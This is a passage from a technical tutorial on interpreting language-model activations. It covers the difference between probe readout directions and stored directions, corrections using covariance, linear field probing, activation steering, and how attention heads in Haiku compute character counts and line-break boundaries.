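To test whether the rotation follows the line width or depends only on the count, a researcher could compare the same counts, such as 1 to 75, in text wrapped at 100 and at 150 characters, using the same two components and the same centre for both. If the rotation follows the line width, a count of 50 should be about halfway round in the narrower text and a third of the way round in the wider text. If it depends only on the count, a count of 50 should be in the same place in both. Repeating the original measurement at a width of 100 would not be enough, because the cosine curves stretch to fit whatever range of counts the researcher analyses. Their fitted periods would shrink to about 113 and 123 either way.

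## Telling readout directions from stored directions

Each weight vector in a probe family is a readout direction, the direction along which the probe best separates its value from the others. The stored direction is the direction in which the activation moves when the value changes, and researchers estimate it from class means. The two often differ because a good probe has to respond to the value and also cancel whatever else varies in the same part of the activation.

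### One signal and one source of noise

Suppose that a network has two units (two coordinates of the activation). Unit 1 contains the value s plus some noise d, and unit 2 contains only the same noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives exactly s, so the best probe has weights (1, −1). But changing s affects only unit 1, so the stored direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees from the probe's direction. Anyone who assumed the weights show where the network stores s would wrongly include unit 2.

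The angle can be much larger. If unit 2 contains only a tenth of the noise, so that x₂ = d/10, the probe's weights must be (1, −10) to cancel the noise. The weight vector is then 84 degrees from the stored direction and lies almost entirely along unit 2, which contains no information about s.

The two-unit example comes from neuroscience. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned against reading classifier weights as maps of brain activity. In their version, d is a distracting signal, such as a heartbeat, that two sensors both pick up. They note that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

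Imperfect cancellation also helps. In a second example, two classes have means of −1.5 and 1.5 in unit 1 and the same mean in unit 2, but the noise in the two units is negatively correlated. The best classifier gives unit 2 twice the weight of unit 1. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for unit 1, 0.04 for unit 2, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

### Recovering the stored direction

Haufe and colleagues give a correction that turns a weight vector w into an estimate of the stored direction:

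a = Σw / Var(w·x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of units varies together, and Var(w·x) is the variance of the probe's output. If s and d are independent and both have a variance of 1, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives

(2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

The probe's output is s, which has variance 1, so a = (1, 0), as it should be. Other variances give the same answer.

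The correction works because each entry of Σw is the covariance between one unit and the probe's output. Dividing that entry by the variance of the output gives the slope of the reverse regression, which predicts the unit from the output. Unit 2 helps compute s but does not vary with s, so its slope is zero.

This calculation needs no labels, so a researcher can apply it to a published probe using only activations from the same model. If labels are available, using class means is simpler. For an unpenalised least-squares probe that separates two classes, the corrected vector points exactly along the difference between the class means.

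Haufe and colleagues tested how much the correction matters by simulating an eight-by-eight grid of sensors in which 10% of the data came from the signal, 60% from a distractor and 30% from random noise. They trained logistic classifiers on 100 such datasets and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation averaged 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. After correction, it was between 0.96 and 0.99. The uncorrected weights were also large in a corner of the grid that had no signal. This false patch was stable enough across datasets to pass a significance test, so getting the same weights from a second sample doesn't rule out this mistake.

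Scalp recordings of electrical activity allow a check based on physics, because a small source in the brain produces a smooth pattern across the sensors. For five rhythms extracted from a recording of a person resting with closed eyes, a single source fitted the corrected patterns with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but fitted the weights with correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

Neither the correction nor class means can separate the value from other things that vary with it. If high counts occur only in wide lines, both methods will give a direction for the count that includes part of the model's representation of line width.

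### How a penalty changes both directions

Penalties complicate the comparison. In the two-unit example, an L2 penalty of strength λ (on the scale of the variances) makes the weights a multiple of (1 + λ, −1) and the corrected vector a multiple of (1 + 2λ, λ).

| Penalty λ | Weights | Angle from (1, 0) | Corrected vector | Angle from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 45° | (1, 0) | 0° |
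| 1 | (2, −1) | 27° | (3, 1) | 18° |
| 9 | (10, −1) | 6° | (19, 9) | 25° |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | (2, 1) | 27° |

A strong penalty pushes the weight on unit 2, which only serves to cancel noise, towards zero. This moves the weights towards the stored direction, but the probe's output now contains noise. Because unit 2 varies with that noise, the correction wrongly assigns part of the signal to unit 2.

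Haufe and colleagues derive the same limit for classifiers with two classes. They still recommend a penalty when data are scarce, as long as the researcher chooses its strength by testing on held-out data. When they chose the penalty this way in simulations, the corrected vectors remained accurate. A corrected vector is unreliable if its probe predicts poorly.

### What noise does to a family of probes

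In a probe family, noise affects the angles between the probes as well as the direction of each one. Suppose that the tokens with each value have a normal distribution around their class mean, and that this scatter has the same covariance matrix S for every value. Let m_k be the class mean for k minus the average of all the class means. If the values are equally common, a softmax classifier with plenty of data and no penalty learns, after centring,

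w_k = S⁻¹m_k

The inverse S⁻¹ shrinks directions in which the tokens scatter widely and magnifies those in which they scatter little. The dot product of two probes is

w_j·w_k = m_jᵀ S⁻² m_k

so the cosine similarities between probes depend on both the arrangement of the class means and the shape of the noise.

For example, place eight class means at equal steps of 45 degrees around a circle of radius 1, and give the scatter a standard deviation of 0.2 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The probe for the value at 45 degrees then points at 76 degrees, because the vertical direction is less noisy. The similarities change too:

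| Positions of the two values | Cosine of their class means | Cosine of their probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 45° | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 45° and 90° | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 45° and 135° | 0 | 0.88 |

Judging by the probes alone, the model would seem to crowd some values together and spread others apart, even though the class means are evenly spaced. S⁻¹ enters each dot product twice, so halving the standard deviation of the noise in the dimensions of a faster wave makes that wave sixteen times as strong in the probes' similarities. This can create ringing that the class means lack.

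In a language model, the "noise" includes everything that varies among tokens with the same count, such as topic, grammar and the current word. This noise depends on the text, so a probe family trained on source code could have different weight vectors from one trained on court rulings, even if the model stores the count the same way in both.

In Haiku's results, six components capture 95% of the variance of the class means but only 82% of the variance of the probe weights. Noise may also explain part of this gap. If the class means differ slightly in directions with very little scatter, S⁻¹ magnifies those differences and spreads the weights over more dimensions.

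### Correcting and checking a family

Multiplying each probe by S gives back its class mean:

S·w_k = m_k

The covariance matrix must be S, which measures scatter within each value, not the covariance Σ of all the activations. With two classes, both matrices give the same direction. But in the circle example, Σ also includes the variation between the eight class means, which is much larger than the scatter. Using S turns the probe for 45 degrees from 76 degrees to exactly 45, but using Σ turns it only to 75. Both matrices recover the correct subspace for the whole family, but only S recovers the individual class means.

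A researcher can compute S·w_k without inverting S, or even computing all of it. For each token, the researcher subtracts the class mean from the activation, and the probe's average response to that class from the probe's response. S·w_k is the average product of these two differences.

The readout and stored directions agree for the whole family if the scatter has the same variance in every direction. They also agree under a weaker condition, where the scatter within the subspace of the class means has equal variance in all directions and is uncorrelated with the scatter outside it. The two-unit example fails the second part of this condition because the noise in units 1 and 2 is correlated. Plotting the scatter only within the subspace of the class means would therefore not show the problem.

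Three comparisons show how well the directions agree in practice:

1. The cosine between each centred probe and its own centred class mean shows how far apart the two directions are.
2. The full table of similarities between probes, set beside the same table for class means, shows whether the noise distorts the arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in both tables for Haiku, so the probes' noise correction cannot be its only cause.
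3. The cosine between S·w_k and the class mean shows whether the formula for normal classes describes the probes. A low value could mean that the penalty is too strong, that there are too few tokens, or that the scatter differs between values.

A very strong L2 penalty can also produce agreement in the first comparison, even if the noise differs between directions. When the values are equally common, such a penalty makes softmax weights proportional to the centred class means whatever the noise. If the penalty caused the agreement, refitting with a weaker one would turn the probes away from the class means.

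### Treating the family as one map

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, treat the whole probe family as a single object, a method they call linear field probing. A linear field probe extracts a function from an activation, with a number for every possible value of the quantity, whereas an ordinary probe extracts only one number, such as the character count. For example, the 150 responses of a character-count family to one token form a function of the count.

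In symbols, a map Ψ assigns a weight vector to each value z, and the function that the probe reads from an activation x is

f(z) = x·Ψ(z)

In a trained family, Ψ(42) is the weight vector of the probe for the value 42. As the value changes smoothly, Ψ should trace a smooth curve. This curve also defines probes for values between the trained ones. For a quantity with two dimensions, such as a position on a map, Ψ would trace a surface.

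Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of this curve or surface completely determines which functions a linear readout can produce. The reason is easy to see for a finite family. Only the part of the activation inside the probe space affects the responses, and that part is some weighted sum of the probes, Σ_j c_j w_j. The response of the probe for k is therefore

Σ_j c_j (w_j·w_k)

leaving out the bias, which is the same for every token. Every possible pattern of responses is thus a weighted sum of the columns in the table of dot products. Rotating the whole family leaves this table unchanged, so it leaves the possible patterns unchanged too.

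The arrangement of the weight vectors limits how a probe family can represent uncertainty. If the vectors are evenly spaced along a straight line through the origin, the responses to any token rise or fall steadily with the value. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, the responses form a wave with one peak. In either case, no activation can produce equal peaks at 30 and 90 with a dip at 60, which might be the appropriate response when the count could be either 30 or 90. Adding a second pair of dimensions, in which the weight vectors go around the circle twice, makes two peaks possible.

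The theorem describes which functions a linear readout could produce. It does not establish which activations occur or whether later layers read the same functions. Because Ψ consists of readout directions, its curve can differ in shape from the curve of class means. The theorem also requires dot products, because cosine similarities discard the lengths of the weight vectors.

### A model that infers an average

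*The Shape of Beliefs* applies linear field probing to a task in which Llama 3.2 has to infer the mean of a distribution. The prompt is a list of whole numbers, such as 533, 460 and 689, drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions come to match that distribution. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the researchers can read the full predicted distribution from a single prediction step. They took the activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number.

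The activations for different means, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve. The activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean fixed at 500, formed a second curve roughly at right angles to the first. Similar curves appeared in other models from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families.

The nine probes were accurate at every layer, and the paper argues that they form a continuous field, partly because each probe's weight vector can be predicted from its neighbours'. The cosine similarity between probes also changes smoothly with the distance between their means, and a probe's accuracy on more distant pairs of means falls at about the same rate. Probes for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, should not show this pattern. The paper also stresses that the similarities describe how to read out the mean, not where the activations lie. The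 probes spanned more dimensions in deeper layers, except at the last one. Since noise and penalties both affect weight vectors, this rise is not direct evidence that the stored curve gains dimensions. Measuring how many dimensions the class means span at each layer would test that.

### Steering along a line or along the curve

Steering means changing an activation and observing how the model's output changes. The researchers took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and tried to make the model predict numbers around 500, without changing the standard deviation of 100. The simplest method adds half of the difference between the class means for 700 and 300:

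x_new = x + ½(m₇₀₀ − m₃₀₀)

This moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. The second method fitted a smooth curve through the class means and moved the activation along it. The standard deviation of the predictions then stayed close to 100 as their mean shifted.

A straight path need not have failed. Suppose that the model's score for the number n, before the softmax, were

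nm/σ² − n²/(2σ²)

where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The softmax would turn these scores into a normal distribution, and changing m would move the activation along a straight line. Halfway between 300 and 700, the model would predict a mean of 500 with the same standard deviation. (This leaves out the rescaling that Llama applies before the scores.) The widening is therefore a finding about Llama, and the task alone does not imply it.

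One possible cause is that Llama gives distant numbers too much probability. In a normal distribution with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, 300 is about 3,000 times less likely than 700. If Llama makes it only 150 times less likely, and does the same to 700 when the mean is 300, averaging the two sets of scores makes 300 about 60% as likely as 500. With exact normal distributions, 300 would be only 14% as likely as 500.

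Llama also predicts wide distributions without steering. In another experiment, the mean of the numbers switched from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted standard deviation rose and took about 300 more numbers to settle back. Straight-line steering changed two properties when the aim was to change one, but the result resembles this naturally occurring state.

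The team then steered with the probes by adding a multiple of w₇₀₀ − w₃₀₀, which again made the predictions depart from the intended family. The right multiple was also unclear, since a weight vector does not determine how far the activation normally moves. A more elaborate method kept only the leading dimensions of the probes' similarity table, fitted a smooth curve there, and used it to choose a new combination of probes for each target mean. This held the standard deviation nearly constant for means between about 300 and 500, but not over the rest of the range up to 700.

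The difference between readout and stored directions may explain why the probes were less reliable for steering. In the two-unit example, adding the weight vector (1, −1) raises unit 1 by 1 and lowers unit 2 by 1. A later layer that computes x₁ − x₂ will read an increase of 2 in the value. Any layer that uses unit 2 to track the noise will get a false reading. Adding (1, 0) instead changes only the value. The paper did not test this explanation. One test would be to multiply the probes by S before steering and see whether the usable range grows.

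Even the curve through the class means may not hold when another property changes. The researchers tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the standard deviation. The predictions did not match the real class means, which suggests that the two properties interact. A path fitted at a standard deviation of 100 may therefore be wrong at 50. For line breaking, the equivalent check would be to compare the curves of counts fitted at two different line widths.

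### The Manifold Probe

Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, estimates readout and stored directions together. It assumes that an activation is the sum of a part that depends only on the value z and a part that depends on everything else:

x = φ(z) + η

It also assumes that z is independent of everything else. Under these assumptions, the average activation at each value is φ(z) plus a constant, so φ is the stored curve.

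The first stage looks for a function of the value that a linear probe can read well. It chooses the function f, the weights w and the bias b together, to minimise

average of (f(z) − w·x − b)²

with penalties for large weights and for functions that bend sharply. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect but useless fit. The method then searches for the next most readable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

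The second stage goes back from the functions to the activations. For each function f_k, it finds the vector u_k that best predicts the activation from f_k(z). The estimated curve is

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

In the two-unit example, where s has variance 1, the first stage finds f = s with weights (1, −1), and the second finds u = (1, 0). The method resembles the correction by Haufe and colleagues, except that its regression uses a known function of the value instead of the probe's output. If the quantity has discrete values and the method keeps every possible function, the estimated curve passes through the centred class means. Keeping only the most readable functions smooths the curve and removes parts that a linear probe cannot recover.

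Modell tested the method on Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and with 17,381 places in the United States. Half of each set was used for training and half for testing. The activations came from the last token of each name. For both dates and places, the functions became easier to read over the first half of the layers, then stayed about as easy to read in the rest.

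Letting the method choose the functions helped for places. The most readable function of location it found had a higher R² on test data than either latitude or longitude, the usual regression targets. Three functions were much more readable than the rest. After a rotation that made the top 32 functions as localised as possible, many of them picked out single states. For dates, the method's only advantage was that it found additional functions, such as those for individual decades.

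For the steering test, Modell chose 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade, and prompted the model to complete their release dates. Each intervention added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title, where z was the target year and φ used three functions. Modell applied 2,240 interventions to each prompt, one for each combination of 32 layers and 70 target years, and measured success as the probability that the model would answer with a year within two years of the target.

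Steering raised this probability most at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade the work came out. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s. These results show that the estimated directions can influence the model's answers about dates.

The factor of 100 makes the result harder to interpret. In the method's own units, φ(z) is already as large as the shift the date normally causes, so the intervention pushed the activation about a hundred times as far. It also left the original date in place. The test compared steered prompts only with unsteered ones, so it does not show whether following the curve works better than a straight path.

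The method's assumptions may not hold exactly either. For instance, release dates vary with genre and subject, so the curve may include some of the model's representation of musical style. Addition failed in *The Shape of Beliefs*, which shows that a value can also interact with other properties. The formula x = φ(z) + η does not allow such interactions.

The method needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions, and Modell estimates that the most advanced models might require tens of thousands. Llama 2-7b's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the training half of the date set provided about 3.6 works per dimension. Examples are easier to collect for character counts, because every token in a wrapped text is one, although tokens from the same document are not independent.

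For smaller datasets, Modell suggests using PCA to reduce the number of dimensions first, but this can discard directions that are useful to the probe. When unit 2 contains only a tenth of the noise, it has so little variance that PCA would drop a direction very close to it, and the probe could no longer use unit 2 to cancel the noise in unit 1.

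## Projecting parts of the model onto the probe directions

A probe family reads a value from a whole activation, but that activation is a sum of vectors from many parts of the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that attention heads in the same layer work independently and that each adds its own vector to the residual stream. Because probes are linear, a probe's response splits into the same parts:

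w_k·x + b_k = w_k·e + Σ_h w_k·a_h + Σ_l w_k·m_l + b_k

Here e is the token's embedding, a_h is the output of head h, and m_l is the output of the MLP in layer l (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately). The term w_k·a_h is head h's share of the response. To plot this share as the head's response curve, a researcher runs the model on labelled text, saves the head's output at every token, averages the outputs for each true value, and projects the averages onto the probes.

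A researcher can also study the head's weights directly. Its QK weights are W_Q, which turns the current token's activation into a query, and W_K, which turns each earlier token's activation into a key. The head matches queries with keys by their dot product. W_OV stands for the head's OV weights.

| Question | Calculation | Does the head have to run on text? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the head add at each true value? | w_k·a_h, averaged for each value | Yes |
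| Which earlier tokens does it match with the current one? | (W_Q u)·(W_K v), for vectors u and v at the current and earlier token | No |
| What would it add if it attended to an earlier token? | w_k·(W_OV v) | No |

### Matching the count with the line width

Haiku has to compare the current character count with the line width, which it represents at the line-break tokens. Gurnee and colleagues traced which features contributed to the prediction in the aluminum prompt and found the heads that make this comparison, which they call boundary heads. One head most strongly matched a feature for a count of about 35 to 50 characters at the current token with a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters at the line break.

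The team then passed the character-count probes through this head's W_Q, because the current token supplies the query, and the line-width probes through its W_K, because the line break supplies the key. They computed the cosine similarity between the probes for every count i and width k before and after this step.

In the residual stream, the probe for a count is most similar to the probe for the same width, but the highest cosine is only about 0.25. After applying the head's query and key weights to the probes, the highest cosine is close to 1 and occurs where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends most strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full. A random head from the same layer shows almost no structure.

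A head's weights can align the vectors for counts and widths, and can also offset which count matches which width. Suppose the vectors for a count and a width both have length 1, each has a component of 0.5 along a shared direction, and their remaining components are at right angles to each other. Their cosine is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the head's weights keep only the shared direction, the cosine becomes 1. For the offset, suppose counts and widths lie on circles, with two degrees per character. A head that rotates the counts by 10 degrees matches a count of 42 with a width of 47. The same rotation works for every line width, so it also matches a count of 90 with a width of 95.

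A cosine near 1 is weak evidence by itself, because if a head's weights reduced all the probes to a single dimension, every cosine would be 1 or −1. The better evidence is that the high values follow a band just off the diagonal, which the random head lacks. Comparing the boundary head with every other head in the layer would be a stronger control than comparing it with one.

The same head can detect the end of a row marked by a different separator, such as a double line break or a vertical bar. W_Q and W_K set the offset, and W_OV separately copies the separator type.

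### Which vectors to pass through the weights

A probe's weight vector is a readout direction, but attention heads receive activations. Passing probes through W_Q and W_K treats them as stored directions, which can misidentify the heads that use the value. In the earlier two-unit example, the stored direction is (1, 0) and the probe is (1, −1). A head with query weights (0, 1) maps the probe to −1, so it seems to use the value, but it reads only unit 2, which the value never affects. A head with query weights (1, 1) maps the probe to 0, so it seems to ignore the value, but its query rises by 1 when the value rises by 1.

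Class means avoid this problem on the input side, but probes are the right choice on the output side, where the aim is to measure how a head changes a readout. Repeating the boundary-head comparison with class means for count and width would show whether the offset depends on the choice of vectors.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for examining attention heads, used real queries and keys to study a different head in Haiku. It computed queries for countries and keys for cities, then subtracted each group's average. The average cosine between a country and its own cities was +0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the country's query and the cities' keys. For cities in other countries, the average query-key cosine was +0.01. The head should therefore attend less to a country's own cities than to foreign ones. The paper tested this on 185 sentences,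 each of which listed five cities as belonging to one country although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

### Several heads for one distance

To measure what the boundary heads add, Gurnee and colleagues then trained another probe family for the number of characters remaining, using only values below 40, and computed the norm (length) of each head's output within that probe space. Each head's norm peaks at a different distance from the end of the line, and the curves overlap. This was expected from the weights, because each head shifts the counts by a different amount. In the paper's appendix, one head hardly shifts them, and two others shift them in opposite directions. Haiku has several sets of boundary heads in different layers, usually about three per set.

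A single boundary head can't determine the distance. Head 0, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, probably because its attention to the line break rises and then falls as the line fills up. If the head mostly adds a fixed vector v multiplied by that attention, its output is the same at any two distances where the attention is the same.

A second head can separate the two distances if its attention peaks elsewhere and it writes in a different direction. With made-up attention values:

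| Characters remaining | First head's attention | Second head's attention | Sum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.1) |
| 17 | 0.5 | 0.8 | (0.5, 0.8) |

It matters that the two heads write in different directions, because if both wrote along the same line, their sum would still be a single number. If that number rose and then fell as distance increased, other pairs of distances would be hard to tell apart.

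Haiku's heads fit this description well. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the space of characters remaining. In that plane, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve along which the values of characters remaining are evenly spaced. Head 0's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Head 1's output changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. After finding the first boundary head, the team correctly predicted that there must be others, because one head could not produce the curve.

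### How heads build the character count

Gurnee and colleagues used the same method to show where the character count comes from. They projected the outputs of Haiku's early attention heads onto the character-count probes and plotted the results in the probes' leading principal components. They left out the MLPs because attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much.

In layer 0, the first layer, each important head writes along what looks like a straight ray, and only the sum of the heads' outputs is curved. The sum can curve because the heads become active at different points in the line. For example, three heads could write at right angles to one another, with the first head's output growing from count 1 to 50 and then staying constant, the second's growing from 50 to 100, and the third's from 100 to 150. As the count rises, their sum would move along the first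 axis, then turn and move parallel to the second, then turn again and move parallel to the third. If the ranges overlapped, the corners would become smooth bends.

In layer 1, individual heads already write curves. A head's output is a weighted average of its linearly transformed inputs, so it can pass on the curvature that layer 0 heads have added to the residual stream.

The team measured how well the heads track the count by adding their outputs, projecting the sum onto the 150 probes and predicting the count whose probe gave the highest result. Five heads in layer 0 reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. If all counts were equally common, these scores would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters, a larger improvement than it appears from the R² values. The heads are still less accurate than a regression on the whole residual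 stream after layer 1, which has an error of about 5 characters. Some of that gap may come from leaving out other parts of the model, and some from reading the count with a different method.

R² is not additive across heads, even though their responses are. A head that only distinguishes counts between 50 and 100 could have a low R² on its own and still be essential to the sum. Removing one head at a time and recalculating the prediction is therefore a better way to rank the heads than scoring each separately.

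### From token lengths to a count

A simple design shows how an attention head could count characters at all. Suppose that a head gives every token since the last line break the same small amount of attention, α, and gives the rest to the line break. It adds nothing for the line break and a vector proportional to the token's length for every other token. After tokens with lengths c₁, c₂ and so on, its output is

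α·(c₁ + c₂ + …)·v

which is proportional to the character count. With α = 0.02, the head can handle up to 50 tokens before it runs out of attention. Its output always lies on a straight line, however, so it doesn't provide the curve that Haiku uses.

Haiku's heads work more roughly. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the line break, then it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The heads switch at different points. Most also attend more to longer tokens.

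To see what the heads write, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

P_cᵀ W_OV E_t

where P_c is the probe for a count of c and E_t is the average embedding of all tokens with t characters. The result is a number for every pair of c and t. It gives the change in the response of the probe for c if the head puts all its attention on a typical token of length t. The team also included the embedding of the line break. This calculation uses the probes as readouts and averages as inputs, so it avoids the mismatch between readout and stored directions.

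Attention determines how to combine the numbers. Suppose that, for the probe for 20, a head's product is +2 for the line break, +1 for a short token and −1 for a long one. With half its attention on the line break and a quarter on each token, the head changes the response by

0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1

One head in layer 0, which the paper calls L0H1, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens and then to roughly the last four to eight tokens:

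| Where L0H1 attends | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Only the line break | Raises the probes for 5 to 20, lowers those for 30 to 80 |
| Only other tokens | Points to a count of about 40 by default |
| Other tokens that are short (under 4 characters) | Also raises 10 to 35 and lowers counts above 40 |
| Other tokens that are long (5 characters or more) | Also lowers 10 to 35 and raises counts above 40 |

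These values are consistent with typical token lengths. If L0H1 attends only to the line break, the line can have only about three other tokens, or about 15 characters. If it no longer attends to the line break, there are about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The correction changes direction at around four characters because the median token length is four characters and the average is 4.5. When L0H1 attends to both the line break and other tokens, its output is a mixture of these cases.

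For layer 1, the team replaced the token embeddings with the layer 0 probes. The product showed that layer 1 heads use the first estimate of the count as well as the token lengths. Because the layer 0 probes serve as inputs here, it would help to check this result with class means.

### What a norm leaves out

The norm of a head's projected output is convenient to plot because it is one number per value, but it doesn't show which value the head writes. Suppose a head writes (cos θ, sin θ), with a different angle θ for each count. Its output identifies the count perfectly, yet its norm is always 1. A head that writes the same vector at every count also has a flat norm curve, but its output carries no information about the count. Subtracting each head's average output before projecting removes such constant vectors.

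The norm also ignores sign, so raising the response of the probe for 10 looks the same as lowering it by the same amount. Norms work reasonably well for Haiku's boundary heads because each head's output is almost one-dimensional and changes mostly in length. For the layer 1 counting heads, whose outputs form curves, a plot of the coordinates or the individual responses is more useful.

The order of averaging and taking the norm matters too. If a head writes (1, 0) on half the tokens with a given count and (−1, 0) on the other half, the average norm is 1, but the norm of the average output is 0. The average norm measures how much the head writes on a typical token, while the norm of the average measures how much of that is consistent across tokens with that count, which is usually more relevant to a response curve.

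### Overlapping probes and chance overlap

Another error arises when a researcher treats the responses of overlapping probes as coordinates. Take two probes, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two head outputs of length 1:

| Head output | Response of first probe | Response of second probe | Norm of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first output seems more than twice as large because it counts towards both probes. In a family of 150 probes, neighbours are so similar that the same direction can count dozens of times.

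The solution is to replace the probes with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space. If the columns of W are this basis, WWᵀa is the part of the output vector a that lies in the probe space, and its norm is correct. Here both outputs get a norm of 1. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of projection to study how Llama-3.1 70B guesses a word from its description, and compared the subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension.

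Some comparison of this kind is necessary because any vector has some overlap with any subspace. A random vector in n dimensions keeps about √(d/n) of its length when projected onto d dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 2-7b's activations:

| Dimensions in the probe space | Length that a random vector keeps |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 6 | 4% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 150 | 19% |

In the six-dimensional case, only about one random vector in 20 keeps more than 5.5%. A head with 15% of its output in those six dimensions is far above chance, but in a 150-dimensional space the same share would be slightly below it. For a large probe family, using only the leading components is therefore better than using the whole space spanned by the weight vectors, which includes directions that are mostly noise.

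Beating random vectors is only a minimum standard, because trained heads do not write in random directions. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly one head's output weights feed into another's input weights in a small model, and reported that most pairs scored well below random matrices of the same shape. They later corrected a software error in their diagram of these scores. Other heads may overlap with the probe directions more than chance because they write to the most heavily used directions in the residual stream. The other heads in the same layer are therefore a useful second baseline.

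### Partial sums

The probes were trained on the full residual stream, which includes the output of every earlier part of the model, and not on the output of single heads. Projecting one head's output onto a probe direction can therefore make the head look important when it is not. In the two-unit example, suppose one head writes the noise d to unit 1 and another writes the same d to unit 2. The probe (1, −1) gives d for the first head and −d for the second. Each head seems to have a strong effect on the readout, but their effects cancel.

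Averaging the outputs for each value removes this effect only if the noise is unrelated to the value. Grammar or position in the document, for example, could vary with the character count. Projecting the sum of the two heads' outputs, as well as each output separately, would reveal the cancellation.

The bias also applies to the whole sum, and there is no natural way to divide it among the heads. Whether leaving it out causes errors depends on the geometry. In the earlier example of five values on a straight line, dropping the biases changes the responses at x = 3 to 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, so the prediction is 5 instead of 3. On a circle, where the probes need no bias, even a partial sum with half the usual length gives the right answer if it points in the right direction. Gurnee and colleagues describe taking the highest dot product and don't mention the biases. Their high R² suggests that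 any omission did little harm, as one would expect if vectors for different counts have similar lengths.

### Terms missing from the attention calculation

Averages also matter when a head compares queries with keys. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a difference δq, and each key as k̄ + δk. Their dot product is

q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

The first two terms are the same for every earlier token, so they cancel in the softmax. The third term remains, but probes with the average removed describe only the last one. The third term can make a head attend more to certain keys whatever the current token is. For example, a boundary head could attend more to the line breaks of wide lines at every count. Similarly, line-width probes trained only at line breaks show which widths match a count, but not how much more the head attends to line breaks than to ordinary words.

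*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes attention heads in the language model Chinchilla that pick out the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. The researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, but only after accounting for the average query and key.

In many models, the match also depends on how far apart two tokens are. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains this for rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key dimensions by an angle proportional to the distance. Multiplying the query and key weights together gives the match only at a distance of zero. If one pair rotates by 0.1 radians per token, the rotation for a line break 20 tokens back is about 115 degrees.

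This is especially relevant to line breaking, because the distance to the last line break grows with the count, so the rotation could supply part of the offset between count and width, or move it. In a model with rotary embeddings, a researcher can include the rotation for typical distances and compare the results. Qwen3-4B, where Bassi and Tomar looked for twisting, is one such model. Gurnee and colleagues describe no such term for Haiku, but the response curves on real text agreed with the predictions from the weights, so a missing term probably doesn't change the main result.

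### Normalisation

Because transformers rescale activations between layers and before the final prediction, the effect of one head depends on everything else in the residual stream. Suppose that the activation is (3, 4), with length 5, and that one head contributed (3, 0). If the researcher keeps the scale fixed, the head's contribution after rescaling to length 1 is (3, 0)/5 = (0.6, 0). But without the head, the activation would be (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The head's true effect is

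(0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.2)

so it also lowers the second coordinate, although it never wrote there.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for heads in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They estimated each head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the scale held fixed, then compared it with the effect of removing the head's output and rescaling again. The estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without this rescaling.

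The 49% applies to the model's final scores, and the error for a probe family could be larger or smaller. If the probes read the residual stream before any rescaling, splitting their responses between heads is exact. The problem arises when a researcher uses the split to predict what a later layer will receive.

### Heads with more than one job

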